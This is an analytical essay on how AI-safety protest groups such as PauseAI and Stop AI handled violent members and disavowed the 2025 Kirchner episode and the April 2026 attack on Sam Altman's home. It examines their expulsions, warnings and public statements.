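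How PauseAI US checks people is less clear. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. She added that Moreno-Gama had been on the global server, not in her organisation's own channels, and had got no further in joining. The global group invites each new volunteer to a one-on-one call, mainly to find them something to do. Its guide for local organisers recommends similar meetings to learn what motivates people. An organiser might notice something worrying in one of these conversations, but the guide has no instructions to look for it.

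### Stop AI and the other organisers

Stop AI's published commitments are brief. On its website, Stop AI calls nonviolent resistance "the only answer", Morgan (2026) reported in *Inside the AI resistance*. The group's proposal promises to condemn anyone who turns violent, but it does not name a person to receive reports or set out a procedure or a range of penalties.

Stop AI has a rule that speaking about violence on its public online forum gets people banned. The rule became widely known in April 2026, when the group disclosed that Moreno-Gama had once asked on the forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes and stopped posting.

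Read literally, the rule would forbid a member from arguing that violence is wrong, so moderators presumably apply it to people who favour violence or want to discuss using it. It is simpler than PauseAI's procedure and easier for newcomers to understand. But it would not apply to Tom, who never mentioned violence. It works best against people who openly say what they have in mind, and they can stop saying it once they know the rule.

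Stop AI's leaders said in the same month that they were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". But in February 2025 one of the group's protesters had jumped on stage at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. According to Transformer, the protester called the speaker, who chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic, a "fucking murderer". PauseAI's protesters promise to avoid such verbal aggression.

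Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that has been mentoring Stop AI, rules out violence "physical or verbal" in *Principle 9. We are a nonviolent network*. It asks members to carry no weapons and wear no masks, so that they remain accountable for what they do. At major actions, it posts trained people in white high-visibility vests to calm tense situations. Neither PauseAI's protest code nor Stop AI's proposal has a rule about weapons or masks. PauseAI asks event organisers to assess risks in advance, brief volunteers and keep an incident log, but its protocol does not require them to have anyone present who is trained in calming a confrontation.

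ControlAI has less need for such rules because it doesn't organise demonstrations, but groups that march together need shared ones. In February 2026 PauseAI joined Pull the Plug, a new British group, and others for a march in London. PauseAI's invitation promised that the march would be nonviolent, legal and arranged in contact with the police, partly so that families could come. Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, which is known for breaking the law in protest, had helped publicise Pull the Plug's launch. Making the march legal allowed PauseAI to take part without relaxing its own code.

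Stop the AI Race has a practical reason to keep its crowds civil, because its supporters want employees of the AI companies to join them. *You should come to the AI protest* tells those employees that they would be marching for a goal their company has already hinted at supporting, not against their employer. They would probably not come back if the crowd shouted abuse at their colleagues.

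## Expelling a member who renounced nonviolence: Stop AI in November 2025

Stop AI had promised to condemn violent members. In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, allegedly punched the group's new leader, Matthew Hall, and told him he was finished with nonviolence. Within a week, the group had expelled Kirchner, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices, and Kirchner had disappeared.

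Most of the evidence about that week comes from Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, another organiser. Kirchner has given no public account. Hall showed a reporter his emergency room discharge form, and Kaufmyn says she went with him to the hospital, where staff checked him for concussion. This supports the claim that someone hit him, but it can't confirm what the two men said to each other.

### The quarrel over the message

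Hall, who goes by Yakko, quit his job and lived on the street for a while before he turned to Catholicism. He began going to political events after a priest advised him to find a community. He joined Stop AI in June 2025 and moved into a house with its three core members, none of whom had a day job, according to KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026). In October he told the station that the housemates fought a lot, partly from stress and partly because they agreed on little except the need to stop superintelligence. The members elected him leader on 28 October.

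Hall wanted the group to talk less about extinction. When people get too scared, he told a student newspaper, "they just kind of shut down", Morgan reports. Kirchner preferred the older message. At a protest outside OpenAI, he said that anyone found guilty of trying to build superintelligence should be tried for the attempted murder of everybody on Earth. He was calling for a lawful remedy rather than violence, but he was also likening engineers to murderers. Friends said Kirchner often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. Hall thought the softer message had made him feel "betrayed and scared".

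### From the planning meeting to the lockdown

On Sunday 16 November, Kirchner argued with the others at a planning meeting about the wording for an upcoming demonstration. He walked out, saying he would go ahead with his own idea. That evening he came back and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about how the money would be used. According to Hall, Kirchner then punched him several times in the head.

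Hall said that Kirchner was apologetic on Monday morning but seemed torn. Kirchner complained that the movement was too slow and told Hall that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Members of the group phoned the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of the call. Stop AI later wrote in a statement that it had met Kirchner on the day of the assault, and that he had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. These dates don't quite fit an assault on Sunday evening and an apology the next morning, though there may have been two conversations.

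The group expelled him that week without announcing it, and has not given the exact day. Members were still in touch with him on Thursday evening.

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due to speak to reporters on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. with Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter, before a hearing about their blockades of OpenAI. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes the press release, which still listed him as a speaker. He missed the hearing, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest, KQED reported.

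Colleagues who went to his West Oakland apartment found the door ajar. His phone and laptop were on the bed, and his bicycle and camping gear were gone, according to KALW. They called the police again and alerted several AI companies.

Shortly before eleven, the police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside, take off their badges when they left, and avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team told them there was no sign of "active threat activity". Stop AI published its statement the next day.

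### Whether Kirchner threatened anyone

Stop AI wrote that it was "unaware of any specific threat". But according to Goldman, callers told the police that day that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI used milder language with its staff, telling them he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to employees.

Accounts of a weapon differ in the same way. Stop AI wrote only that Hall feared Kirchner "might procure a weapon". Transformer, summarising the statement, reported that the victim had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, wrote that the victim had refused to let him buy one with the group's funds. The statement supports neither version, and Hall has said that he did not know what the money was for. Someone on the police radio said that Kirchner might already have bought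 weapons, and the police later warned that he could be armed and dangerous.

The most likely explanation is that a worry turned into a reported threat as people passed it on. If a frightened member phones the police and says, "He's given up on nonviolence, and I'm scared he'll go to OpenAI and kill someone," a dispatcher with thirty seconds to summarise the call may well report a threat to kill. Some of the callers that week belonged to Stop AI, but nobody has publicly identified every caller, so one of them may have heard Kirchner say something that the group's leaders had not. It is also unclear whether he was near the offices that morning.

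No attack followed. In the first weeks, Kaufmyn suspected that the expelled member had gone camping, while Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote, "I hope he's alive." When a reporter asked about him at a press conference before her trial in 2026, Kaufmyn begged him on the livestream to get in touch, according to Gazetteer SF. He was still missing in July 2026, according to *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), a Hebrew summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The bench warrant is only for missing a hearing on misdemeanour charges from the blockades.

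### What Stop AI admitted and what PauseAI denied

Stop AI's statement was frank about most of what had happened. The group named Kirchner and wrote that he had assaulted another member, renounced nonviolence and "betrayed our core values". It also disclosed that it had stayed in contact with him and had not believed he was an immediate threat. This could have hurt the group's image, since OpenAI's staff had just spent part of a day sheltering from him, but it also helped to excuse the group by explaining why the companies had heard nothing until Friday.

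Stop AI was less frank about who Kirchner was. Its statement called him "one of our members", which was true but understated his role as a cofounder. A reader who knew nothing else about the group could have taken him for a volunteer.

Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and wrote that it wished no harm on anyone, including people developing superintelligence. It did not discuss whether its own warnings of imminent death had affected him, a question critics took up. Kirchner had helped write those warnings, so any influence ran in both directions. Ellen was more willing to raise the subject, asking people on X to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027 and describing Kirchner as having had a mental health crisis.

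Stop AI said it had kept Kirchner away from the money, informed the police, expelled him and notified security at the major American AI companies. Outside evidence supports much of this, since the police received calls and OpenAI received a warning. Even City Journal, which described Kirchner as a would-be assassin and blamed the movement's ideas, credited Stop AI with publicising his disappearance and alerting the police.

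The statement ended with a message to Kirchner. "We care about you," the group wrote, adding that as far as it knew he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". Its last words were the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader objected that this was a poor way to end a notice to people who had been afraid of being shot, and that Kirchner's work on AI had to be over in any case. The objection to the slogan is fair, but the message before it is easier to defend. If Kirchner was armed and undecided, it was important for him to hear that he could still turn back.

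PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically", without a similar message to Kirchner. It called Stop AI "a completely separate organization" with which it had not worked since Stop AI was founded. It recalled the split over illegal protests and volunteered that it had held a joint protest with Kirchner in February 2024.

Morgan quotes a shorter denial from PauseAI, that it "has no affiliation with him or his organization". That was accurate at the time, but on its own it would have left out the joint protest and the fact that Kirchner had met some of Stop AI's other early members on PauseAI's Discord server. The longer version is more persuasive because a reporter who later discovered the protest would find that PauseAI US had already mentioned it.

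### Why the reason for a removal matters

Expulsion ends a person's membership whether or not they agree, along with their right to speak for the group, use its money and take part in its decisions. Groups expel people for many reasons, only some of which relate to violence. For example, Holly Elmore removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from PauseAI over peaceful lawbreaking, which was not evidence that either man was dangerous.

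Kirchner's removal from Stop AI was different, although it also came during an internal dispute. It seems unlikely that the winning side was only getting rid of an opponent, even though Hall was both the alleged victim and the leader whose new message Kirchner opposed. Almost any organisation would expel someone who punched a colleague in the head over money, and Stop AI lost a founder by expelling Kirchner.

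Reichstadter's departure is much harder to classify. Goldman reports that after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Stop AI wrote on X that it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner in 2025. The group gave no public reason for removing Reichstadter. Because it stressed in the same post that it had always been nonviolent, a hurried reader could easily have concluded that both men were removed for the same offence. The post also conflicts with Morgan's account, in which Reichstadter left in August amid disputes.

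It is also unclear how fully he had left the group. Futurism described his hunger strike that September as part of his work with Stop AI. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, counted the strike among the group's actions, and in December KQED still called him a member. In 2026 he appeared beside Kaufmyn at the press conference where she appealed to Kirchner. He was her codefendant, which would explain some of this, and reporters may have relied on old information. Perhaps he had lost his say in the group's decisions but stayed friends with its members. Still, people do not normally hold a press conference with someone they have expelled as a danger to others.

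Stop AI could have disciplined Reichstadter for violent language before 2025. In September 2024 he wrote that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Techdirt reprinted the remark in an article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also noted that Stop AI and PauseAI both forbade "even joking about violence". Reichstadter was still a leading figure in the group the following summer, though a newcomer who posted the same sentence on Stop AI's forum today would presumably be banned. The remark was conditional, and he describes his own protests as nonviolent. Outside the courthouse on the morning Kirchner disappeared, he said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes".

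Stop AI could have avoided the confusion by adding "Reichstadter left over disagreements unrelated to violence", if that is what happened. Groups are often reluctant to give reasons because they want to protect people's privacy or fear a lawsuit. But the silence was unfair to Reichstadter, whose name appeared next to that of a man wanted by the police. It also makes the group's expulsions less useful as evidence, since outsiders cannot tell which expulsions enforced the promise of nonviolence.

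### What expelling Kirchner could achieve

The most practical benefit of the expulsion was that Kirchner lost any claim to the group's money. The sum was probably small, since Stop AI had described itself online as poor, but a gun does not cost much, and Hall had no way to know what Kirchner wanted to buy. Hall's refusal on Sunday had already protected the funds temporarily, and the expulsion made that protection permanent.

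Expulsion also took away Kirchner's authority to recruit people or announce protests in Stop AI's name. It showed the remaining members, more clearly than any written code could, that even a founder could be expelled for breaking the group's main rule.

From Monday to Friday, Stop AI treated the matter as private, and the people at OpenAI whom Kirchner might have wanted to hurt knew nothing about it. Stop AI had a moral duty to warn them, separate from expelling him. Since a 1976 ruling, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, but the law generally puts no such duty on friends or fellow activists.

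The group had reasons both for and against warning the companies on Monday. By then Kirchner had allegedly beaten a colleague, asked for money without a convincing explanation and declared that he was done with nonviolence. Even if his friends thought there was only one chance in a hundred that he would attack someone, reducing that risk would have justified a few extra guards at OpenAI. But he had apologised and named no target, and his friends knew of no weapon. A warning can also endanger the person it is about, because police who expect a gunman may shoot a frightened man who reaches for his phone.

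The members compromised by telling the police on Monday and the companies on Friday, after he had missed court and left his home open. The evidence was much more alarming by Friday, so they were clearly right to warn the companies then. Their decision not to warn them on Monday is more doubtful. They could have phoned OpenAI's security team that day and told it exactly what they knew, including that they had heard no threat. That would have given the company four days to prepare and might have prevented some of the exaggeration that followed.

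The main drawback of expelling a member is that the group loses contact with him and, with it, most of its ability to restrain him. This was an unusually serious problem in Kirchner's case. He had moved from Seattle to organise in the Bay Area, spent four months in a homeless shelter, and lived for a time with the other core members in West Oakland. They were the people most likely to notice that he was getting worse, and perhaps the only ones who could have talked him out of something. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she could see he was very depressed and had wanted to help, but that he was always guarded.

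The expulsion did not necessarily drive him away. He had allegedly renounced nonviolence before the group removed him, and he was due in court on the morning he vanished. Stop AI's members tried to limit the damage by staying in touch with him after the assault. Another group in this position could formalise that by removing the person from every role and asking one friend, preferably not the victim, to keep calling.

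Rationalists, a Bay Area community concerned with clear reasoning and the dangers of AI, had earlier dealt with a group around Ziz LaSota. Organisers stopped admitting LaSota to their events. In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three companions who were protesting at a rationalist retreat north of San Francisco. Prosecutors later charged several people linked to the group with murder. Exclusion protected the organisers' gatherings, but the group's members still had a leader, their own ideas and each other, whereas Kirchner, as far as anyone knows, left Stop AI by himself.

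Stop AI has not made clear whether Kirchner could rejoin. In her 2026 appeal to him, Kaufmyn said that everyone could learn from past mistakes and "go forward in unity and fight this together". She was speaking kindly to a missing man who may be in danger, and it would be unfair to read her words as policy. But if he reappeared, the group would have to decide whether caring about him meant letting him organise again.

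### What the group changed

Hall's softer message had been one of the causes of the quarrel, and the group softened its message further afterwards. Its members had once chanted and carried banners saying that AI would kill everyone. By early 2026, Morgan found, the organisers were also talking about surveillance, autonomous weapons, job losses and the resources that AI consumes. "We don't want the message to be all doom," Kaufmyn said. She still believed that AI could cause human extinction. On the morning Kirchner disappeared, she had told reporters there was a credible risk of it within one to three years.

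Widening the message may help by giving newcomers reasons to join that don't depend on expecting to die soon, and by giving existing members something they might win. A campaigner who helps to stop one surveillance contract has made progress, while someone who cares only about extinction may go for years without seeing any. Kirchner allegedly complained that the movement was going too slowly. But members who are convinced that extinction is near may see the wider message as a retreat, as he apparently did.

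The mentors from Extinction Rebellion, the climate group, are working on how Stop AI's members treat each other. Extinction Rebellion practises what it calls "regenerative culture", building healthy relationships through mutual care, and Kaufmyn said Stop AI wanted a stronger internal culture of its own. That is a sensible response to a household of full-time activists who were exhausted and constantly arguing, but it would not by itself establish when a member should phone OpenAI or who should make the call.

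Levy described Hall as Stop AI's interim leader in November 2025. By April 2026, the group had five coleaders. Sharing the work may take some strain off each of them, and if one became dangerous, the other four would have the authority to act.

The change of tone was clearest at the group's last public event of 2025, "A Vigil for Humanity". Members held lanterns outside San Francisco City Hall instead of going to an AI company's offices. They still warned about extinction, but they also prayed for the protection of every human life, including people who work at AI companies. "We think their lives are sacred and important too," one member said. At an earlier Stop AI protest, someone dressed as a robot with OpenAI's logo had pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

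## Disavowing an attacker: the statements after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody, and the police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He had posted on PauseAI's chat server and asked a question on Stop AI's forum, and the protest groups had to answer for him although they barely knew him. Five months earlier, Stop AI had had to explain what it had done about Kirchner, one of its founders, who had lived with other members.

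When he was arrested, the suspect was carrying a document about killing Altman and humanity's "impending extinction", according to the federal complaint described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder. In May he pleaded not guilty to that charge, and the judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In July the lawyer, Diamond Ward, said the suspect had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco. A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

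### The parts of a disavowal

In a full disavowal, a group condemns the act, expresses concern for the victim, explains its connection with the suspect and what it did about him, restates its commitment to nonviolence, and replies to its critics.

The table compares four responses. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) came out on the day of the attack, and PauseAI published a much longer statement by 12 April. Stop AI posted on X on 14 April, and Holly Elmore spoke to Goldman on behalf of PauseAI US. Reporters chose which of Stop AI's and Elmore's words to print, so they may have left out parts that seem to be missing from those two responses.

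| Part | PauseAI | Stop AI | Elmore, for PauseAI US | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Condemns the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment | Condemns the violence | Calls the attack "horrible" | Calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" |
| Concern for the victim | Wishes Altman and his family safety and peace | None quoted | None quoted | Relieved that nobody was hurt; thoughts are with Altman and his family |
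| Connection with the suspect | Two years on its public server, but no role | Joined its public forum, but never a member | Used the global server, not her group's own channels | None mentioned |
| What the group did | Gave one warning, banned him after the attack, began deleting his messages and stopped | Told him that speaking about violence would get him banned | Vets its volunteers | None mentioned |
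| Commitment | Will go on condemning violence and moderating its spaces | Leaders are committed to nonviolence in what they do and say | Her group has always clearly prohibited violence | Violence and intimidation have no place in the debate about AI |
| Reply to critics | Calls attempts to blame the movement opportunistic | None quoted | Says people have smeared her | None |

The middle two rows are the most informative, because reporters and investigators can check them.

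The Future of Life Institute had the easiest task, since the suspect had not posted on any forum it ran. It was the only one of the four to urge the authorities to prosecute whoever was responsible to the fullest extent of the law. It did not mention that it is PauseAI's largest single funder. The omission is fairly minor, because the institute may not have known on the first day that the suspect had used PauseAI's server.

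Elmore talked mostly about how the attack had affected her own group. She had been flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about the attacker when she landed. Her frustration is understandable, but a sentence about Altman's family would have helped her case more than the complaint about being smeared.

Others, who had no connection with the suspect, addressed the argument about blame. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected the idea that talking about extinction incites violence. "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones," he wrote, and he asked people to correct that misunderstanding wherever they saw it. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky explained his views on violence at length in an essay that month.

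Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. In a Washington Post interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, he said he did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he conceded that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme acts, and said preventing radicalisation therefore had to be an "active, ongoing effort". This advice is more useful than another promise of nonviolence because it gives the community something to do and doesn't depend on settling who was to blame.

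The official statements largely failed to address people who approved of the attack. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that some people on X called the attacker a hero or the attack justified. PauseAI's statement devoted two paragraphs to commentators who blamed the movement and none to the people who were cheering. Those people may mostly have been strangers with no interest in AI safety, but the next attacker is more likely to be among them than among PauseAI's critics.

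### What PauseAI disclosed

PauseAI disputed online commentators' description of the suspect as a "PauseAI activist". It said that, apart from posting 34 messages on its public server, he had held no role, taken part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support.

The label "follower" is harder to dismiss. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) at first reported that the attacker was apparently a follower of PauseAI, and later added the group's denial that he had been an activist. Both descriptions can be true, because a man who spends two years on a group's server is following it in the ordinary sense, even if he does nothing else. He wrote only 34 messages there, but that count doesn't show how much he read.

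PauseAI disclosed that moderators had flagged one of his messages as "ambiguous" and warned him "out of caution". It did not quote the message, which read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had posted it on 3 December 2025. According to The Decoder, a moderator replied that calls for violence would result in a ban.

PauseAI deserves some credit because its moderator picked out the message and saw what it might mean, even though it contained no violent words and many people who campaign for a treaty could have written it. The weakness is that, as far as anyone has reported, PauseAI did nothing further. Duffy writes that Moreno-Gama kept his account and that PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he had posted in the weeks before the attack. PauseAI's statement did not give the date of the warning or mention that he kept posting after it.

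It is unclear whether anyone at PauseAI could have learned more. From January to March he published six long essays on Substack, including one that praised a "warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. A moderator who had read that essay would have had good reason to call the police. But he published the essays under his own name, and on Discord he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The nickname was also a weak warning sign on a server where many members worry about AI and read science fiction.

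The ban is weak evidence of vigilance because it came after the attack. PauseAI's disclosure that a moderator had begun deleting his messages is more impressive. Critics could easily have presented the deletions as a cover-up, so the group had a reason to keep quiet if it thought nobody had noticed. But it may have expected someone to notice, in which case it was wise to explain first. It did not disclose how many messages the moderator had deleted.

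PauseAI ended its statement by inviting scrutiny from journalists and investigators and saying it had "nothing to hide". It could have supported this claim by publishing all 34 messages, but there was reason not to, because they were potential evidence in a criminal case. Without them, outsiders have to trust PauseAI's judgement that none contained an explicit call to violence.

### Denying that someone belonged

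PauseAI and Stop AI both said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI's members sign a code of conduct, so the organisation can at least check for a signature. A loose protest group often has no comparable record, so it can deny that someone was a member without knowing whether he attended its protests.

PauseAI's list of things he had not done is therefore better than a plain denial, because each item could be disproved. A photograph of him at a demonstration, for example, would disprove the claim that he attended no events. But the list is also quite hard to verify for an organisation with more than fifteen national groups, some of which hold events open to anyone. He also lived in the United States, where a separate organisation runs most PauseAI events.

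Elmore was more cautious about that organisation. She told Goldman there was "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us", which leaves open some minor contact, such as an email or attendance at a meeting. She also said he "didn't get any further in onboarding". This slightly undercuts the usual description of the server as a public space open to anyone, because if joining it is the first stage of becoming a volunteer, he had completed that stage before stopping.

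Whether he was a member matters less than what each group knew about him and could have done. By that standard, PauseAI had more to explain than Stop AI, because he spent two years on its server and its moderators had already noticed him.

PauseAI also called him a "lone individual", but it had no way of knowing whether he had acted alone. In June the San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. They thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and nothing suggests that she had any link to PauseAI. Still, the group would have done better to say only that he had not acted with its help.

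### The question on Stop AI's forum

In Stop AI's much shorter account, Moreno-Gama asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", received a firm yes, and never posted again. Stop AI dated the exchange to several months before the attack, and CNN placed it in early 2026.

The answer was right, and the rule kept talk of violence off the forum, as intended. But Stop AI could not learn from either why he had asked. He may have been a nervous newcomer checking the rules, someone who wanted to argue against violence and worried that a moderator would misread him, or someone looking for people who would discuss an attack. A second question, such as "What did you want to talk about?", might have distinguished these possibilities, though a man planning an attack would probably have lied.

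If CNN's date is right, he asked the question after PauseAI's moderator had threatened him with a ban, and may have asked it because of that threat. Each group then had a small, ambiguous piece of evidence, and the two pieces together were more worrying than either alone. Neither group could have been expected to combine them, because the groups had separate forums and little contact, and a shared list of people who had asked odd questions would mostly have contained harmless people.

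He was more explicit outside the groups' forums. Duffy reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of an American health insurer. Nobody has reported anything as blunt from either group's forum. Perhaps the bans on violent talk had taught him to be careful there. If so, they kept violent talk off the forums but also hid warning signs from moderators.

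Both groups rejected him after the attack. Before it, when he hinted at violence, people in both groups told him it was unwelcome. PauseAI warned him and let him stay, while Stop AI told him a rule and he left of his own accord. Neither group removed him until he was in custody. This is a respectable record, but it doesn't show that either group had recognised him as dangerous.

Stop AI's post also gave a brief reason for removing its cofounders, including Guido Reichstadter, but Goldman's report of the post leaves it out. According to Duffy, the group wrote that it had removed them after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025.

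The explanation fits Kirchner poorly, since the group had earlier accused him of assaulting a colleague, not just of making a statement. It is also unclear which of Reichstadter's remarks the group meant. His comment about AI developers and bullets dates from September 2024. But the post does explain why Stop AI vouched specifically for its "current leadership". The group maintained that its activism had always been nonviolent, while conceding that its founders had sometimes spoken otherwise.

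### Condemning the act while stressing the cause

In its statement, PauseAI condemned the attack and then devoted several paragraphs to the dangers of AI and the need for organised public pressure. It argued that without peaceful movements, the world would be left with "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

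This may be a sincere claim about psychology, that frightened people are less likely to hurt someone if they have a march to attend. It may also sound like a bargain, in which politicians should listen to the peaceful group because the alternative is more attacks. A union would give the same impression if it condemned the beating of a manager and added that such things happen when employers refuse to negotiate. Even if the union were right about the cause, it would still be trying to use the beating to gain leverage.

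Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, objected to this part of PauseAI's response in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He accepted that the group's leaders sincerely opposed violence and agreed that nobody is responsible for everyone who posts on a public server. But he thought presenting PauseAI as "that peaceful path" risked inflaming the situation for little gain. The statement on PauseAI's website makes the same argument but does not contain those exact words, so he may have been reading another version.

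Moreno-Gama's case also doesn't support the psychological claim, though it doesn't refute it. PauseAI described people with no community and nobody urging restraint, but he had access to PauseAI's own community for two years, and one of its moderators did urge restraint. Perhaps the server wasn't enough, and a local group with weekly meetings would have helped him. PauseAI may also have calmed dozens of other people who would otherwise have carried out attacks, but nobody can count them.

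*You can't trust violence* also condemned the attack on the day it happened, arguing that terrorism would discredit the movement and invite a crackdown on dissent. It accused AI companies of "recklessly and criminally endangering all of us" and quoted Martin Luther King's remark that a riot is the language of the unheard. It called the unacceptable danger of AI "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". A commenter replied that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts. The commenter did not think the pause movement was dangerous but told its defenders to treat the attack as a warning.

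The commenter is right that a true belief can lead some people who hold it to violence. But that does not mean a group must stop mentioning its cause whenever someone commits a crime for it. An anti-abortion group condemning the bombing of a clinic, for example, could repeat its view on abortion without calling the clinic's doctors murderers on the day someone tried to kill them.

Mowshowitz makes roughly the same distinction. He thinks people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, as a claim about cause and effect. He asks them to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think these statements are accurate. PauseAI's statement easily meets this standard because it described a danger from AI without accusing Altman of anything, and counted him among the people who deserve to be safe. *You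 can't trust violence* does worse because it accused companies like Altman's of criminal conduct within hours of the attack on him.

### Charges of opportunism

PauseAI accused a "handful of commentators" of seizing on the attack to discredit peaceful advocacy, and called this "as opportunistic as it is wrong". It probably meant people like Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who had written that "doomers" needed to look at what they had "helped incite". Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney whose office was prosecuting Stop AI's members for their blockade, called for reflection on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

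Altman had also blamed words, at first those of a New Yorker profile. In a blog post on the day of the attack, he linked the attack to the profile, which was critical of him and which he called "incendiary". He later withdrew the word as a poor choice made on a hard day. Moreno-Gama's document was about human extinction, so if anything he had read influenced him, it was unlikely to be a profile of Altman's management style.

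The movement's defenders replied that AI executives had used the same frightening language for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The quotation is a good answer to the charge that only activists talk this way, but it does not show that such talk is harmless. If warnings of extinction can push a disturbed young man towards violence, Altman's could have too.

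After the attack, two OpenAI employees briefly disagreed in public about critics of AI. Chris Lehane, the head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, objected to lumping all critics together as doomers. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe wrote that he had got the wrong impression and that Lehane accepted there were legitimate reasons to question AI. Some of the anger on both sides that week was probably also a reaction to partial quotations.

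PauseAI can also be accused of opportunism. In its statement, the group claimed that most people already want a pause, said that turning concern into policy takes organised public participation, and added, "This is the gap PauseAI fills." A reader could fairly describe this as recruiting. The group had some excuse, because it was defending its purpose against people who thought it should not exist, but its critics could claim that they were only responding to events too.

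Accusing someone of opportunism attacks their motives but doesn't settle whether the groups' warnings influenced Moreno-Gama or he came to their forums because he was already afraid. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody knew. Moreno-Gama's messages might help answer the question, especially if the early ones were calmer than the late ones. Ward's account of psychosis makes the answer harder to find, because the content of a delusion may come from whatever a person has been reading, and with different reading the delusion might have been about something else.

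### How the wording changed

Two days after the attack, a second one was reported at the same address. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and by Monday morning OpenAI was telling reporters that the incident had nothing to do with Altman. Covarrubias still condemned "the attacks" that day, and PauseAI later used the plural too. The mistake was harmless, but it shows how easily statements made under pressure to condemn quickly can get the facts wrong.

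In April, PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for", which describes the group's values. Later that spring, its essay *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* repeated this and added that, "more to the point", attacks like the ones on Altman were morally wrong. Apparently in answer to people like Krishnan, the essay also said "We are not so-called doomers", explaining that PauseAI thinks a pause is entirely achievable. It kept the April statement's argument that despair can lead to violence, but offered readers hope instead of warning them about desperate individuals.

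By about September 2026, PauseAI was applying its commitment to nonviolence to insults. It announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, partly because attacking people's character "is not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". Elmore had been publicly condemning people who worked for AI companies and people who defended or stayed friends with them.

Commenters on the LessWrong announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, argued about whether this made sense. One called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, since people need such criticism to decide whom to trust. Another guessed that PauseAI really objected to Elmore's whole manner and had looked for a principle that would sound less petty. Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut ties but declined to endorse all of its reasoning.

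PauseAI had some basis for applying "nonviolence" to verbal abuse, because its protest code already forbids verbal aggression, but the wording was unfortunate so soon after a real attack. A reader in a hurry who learns that PauseAI dropped an American leader over its commitment to nonviolence might well conclude that she had condoned violence, though even Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of her harshest critics, says she never has. PauseAI could have said that it found her abusive towards people it hoped to persuade. That would have been clearer and fairer to her, and kept "nonviolence" for cases like Moreno-Gama's.

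The same commenters disagreed about Elmore's call for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees, a reference to the tribunals that tried Nazi leaders. One took it as a call for indirect violence by the state. Another replied that civilised societies use criminal trials instead of violence. Both have a point, since a court hears the defence before it punishes anyone, but police will use force to bring in an unwilling defendant.

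## Calling for state force while rejecting private violence

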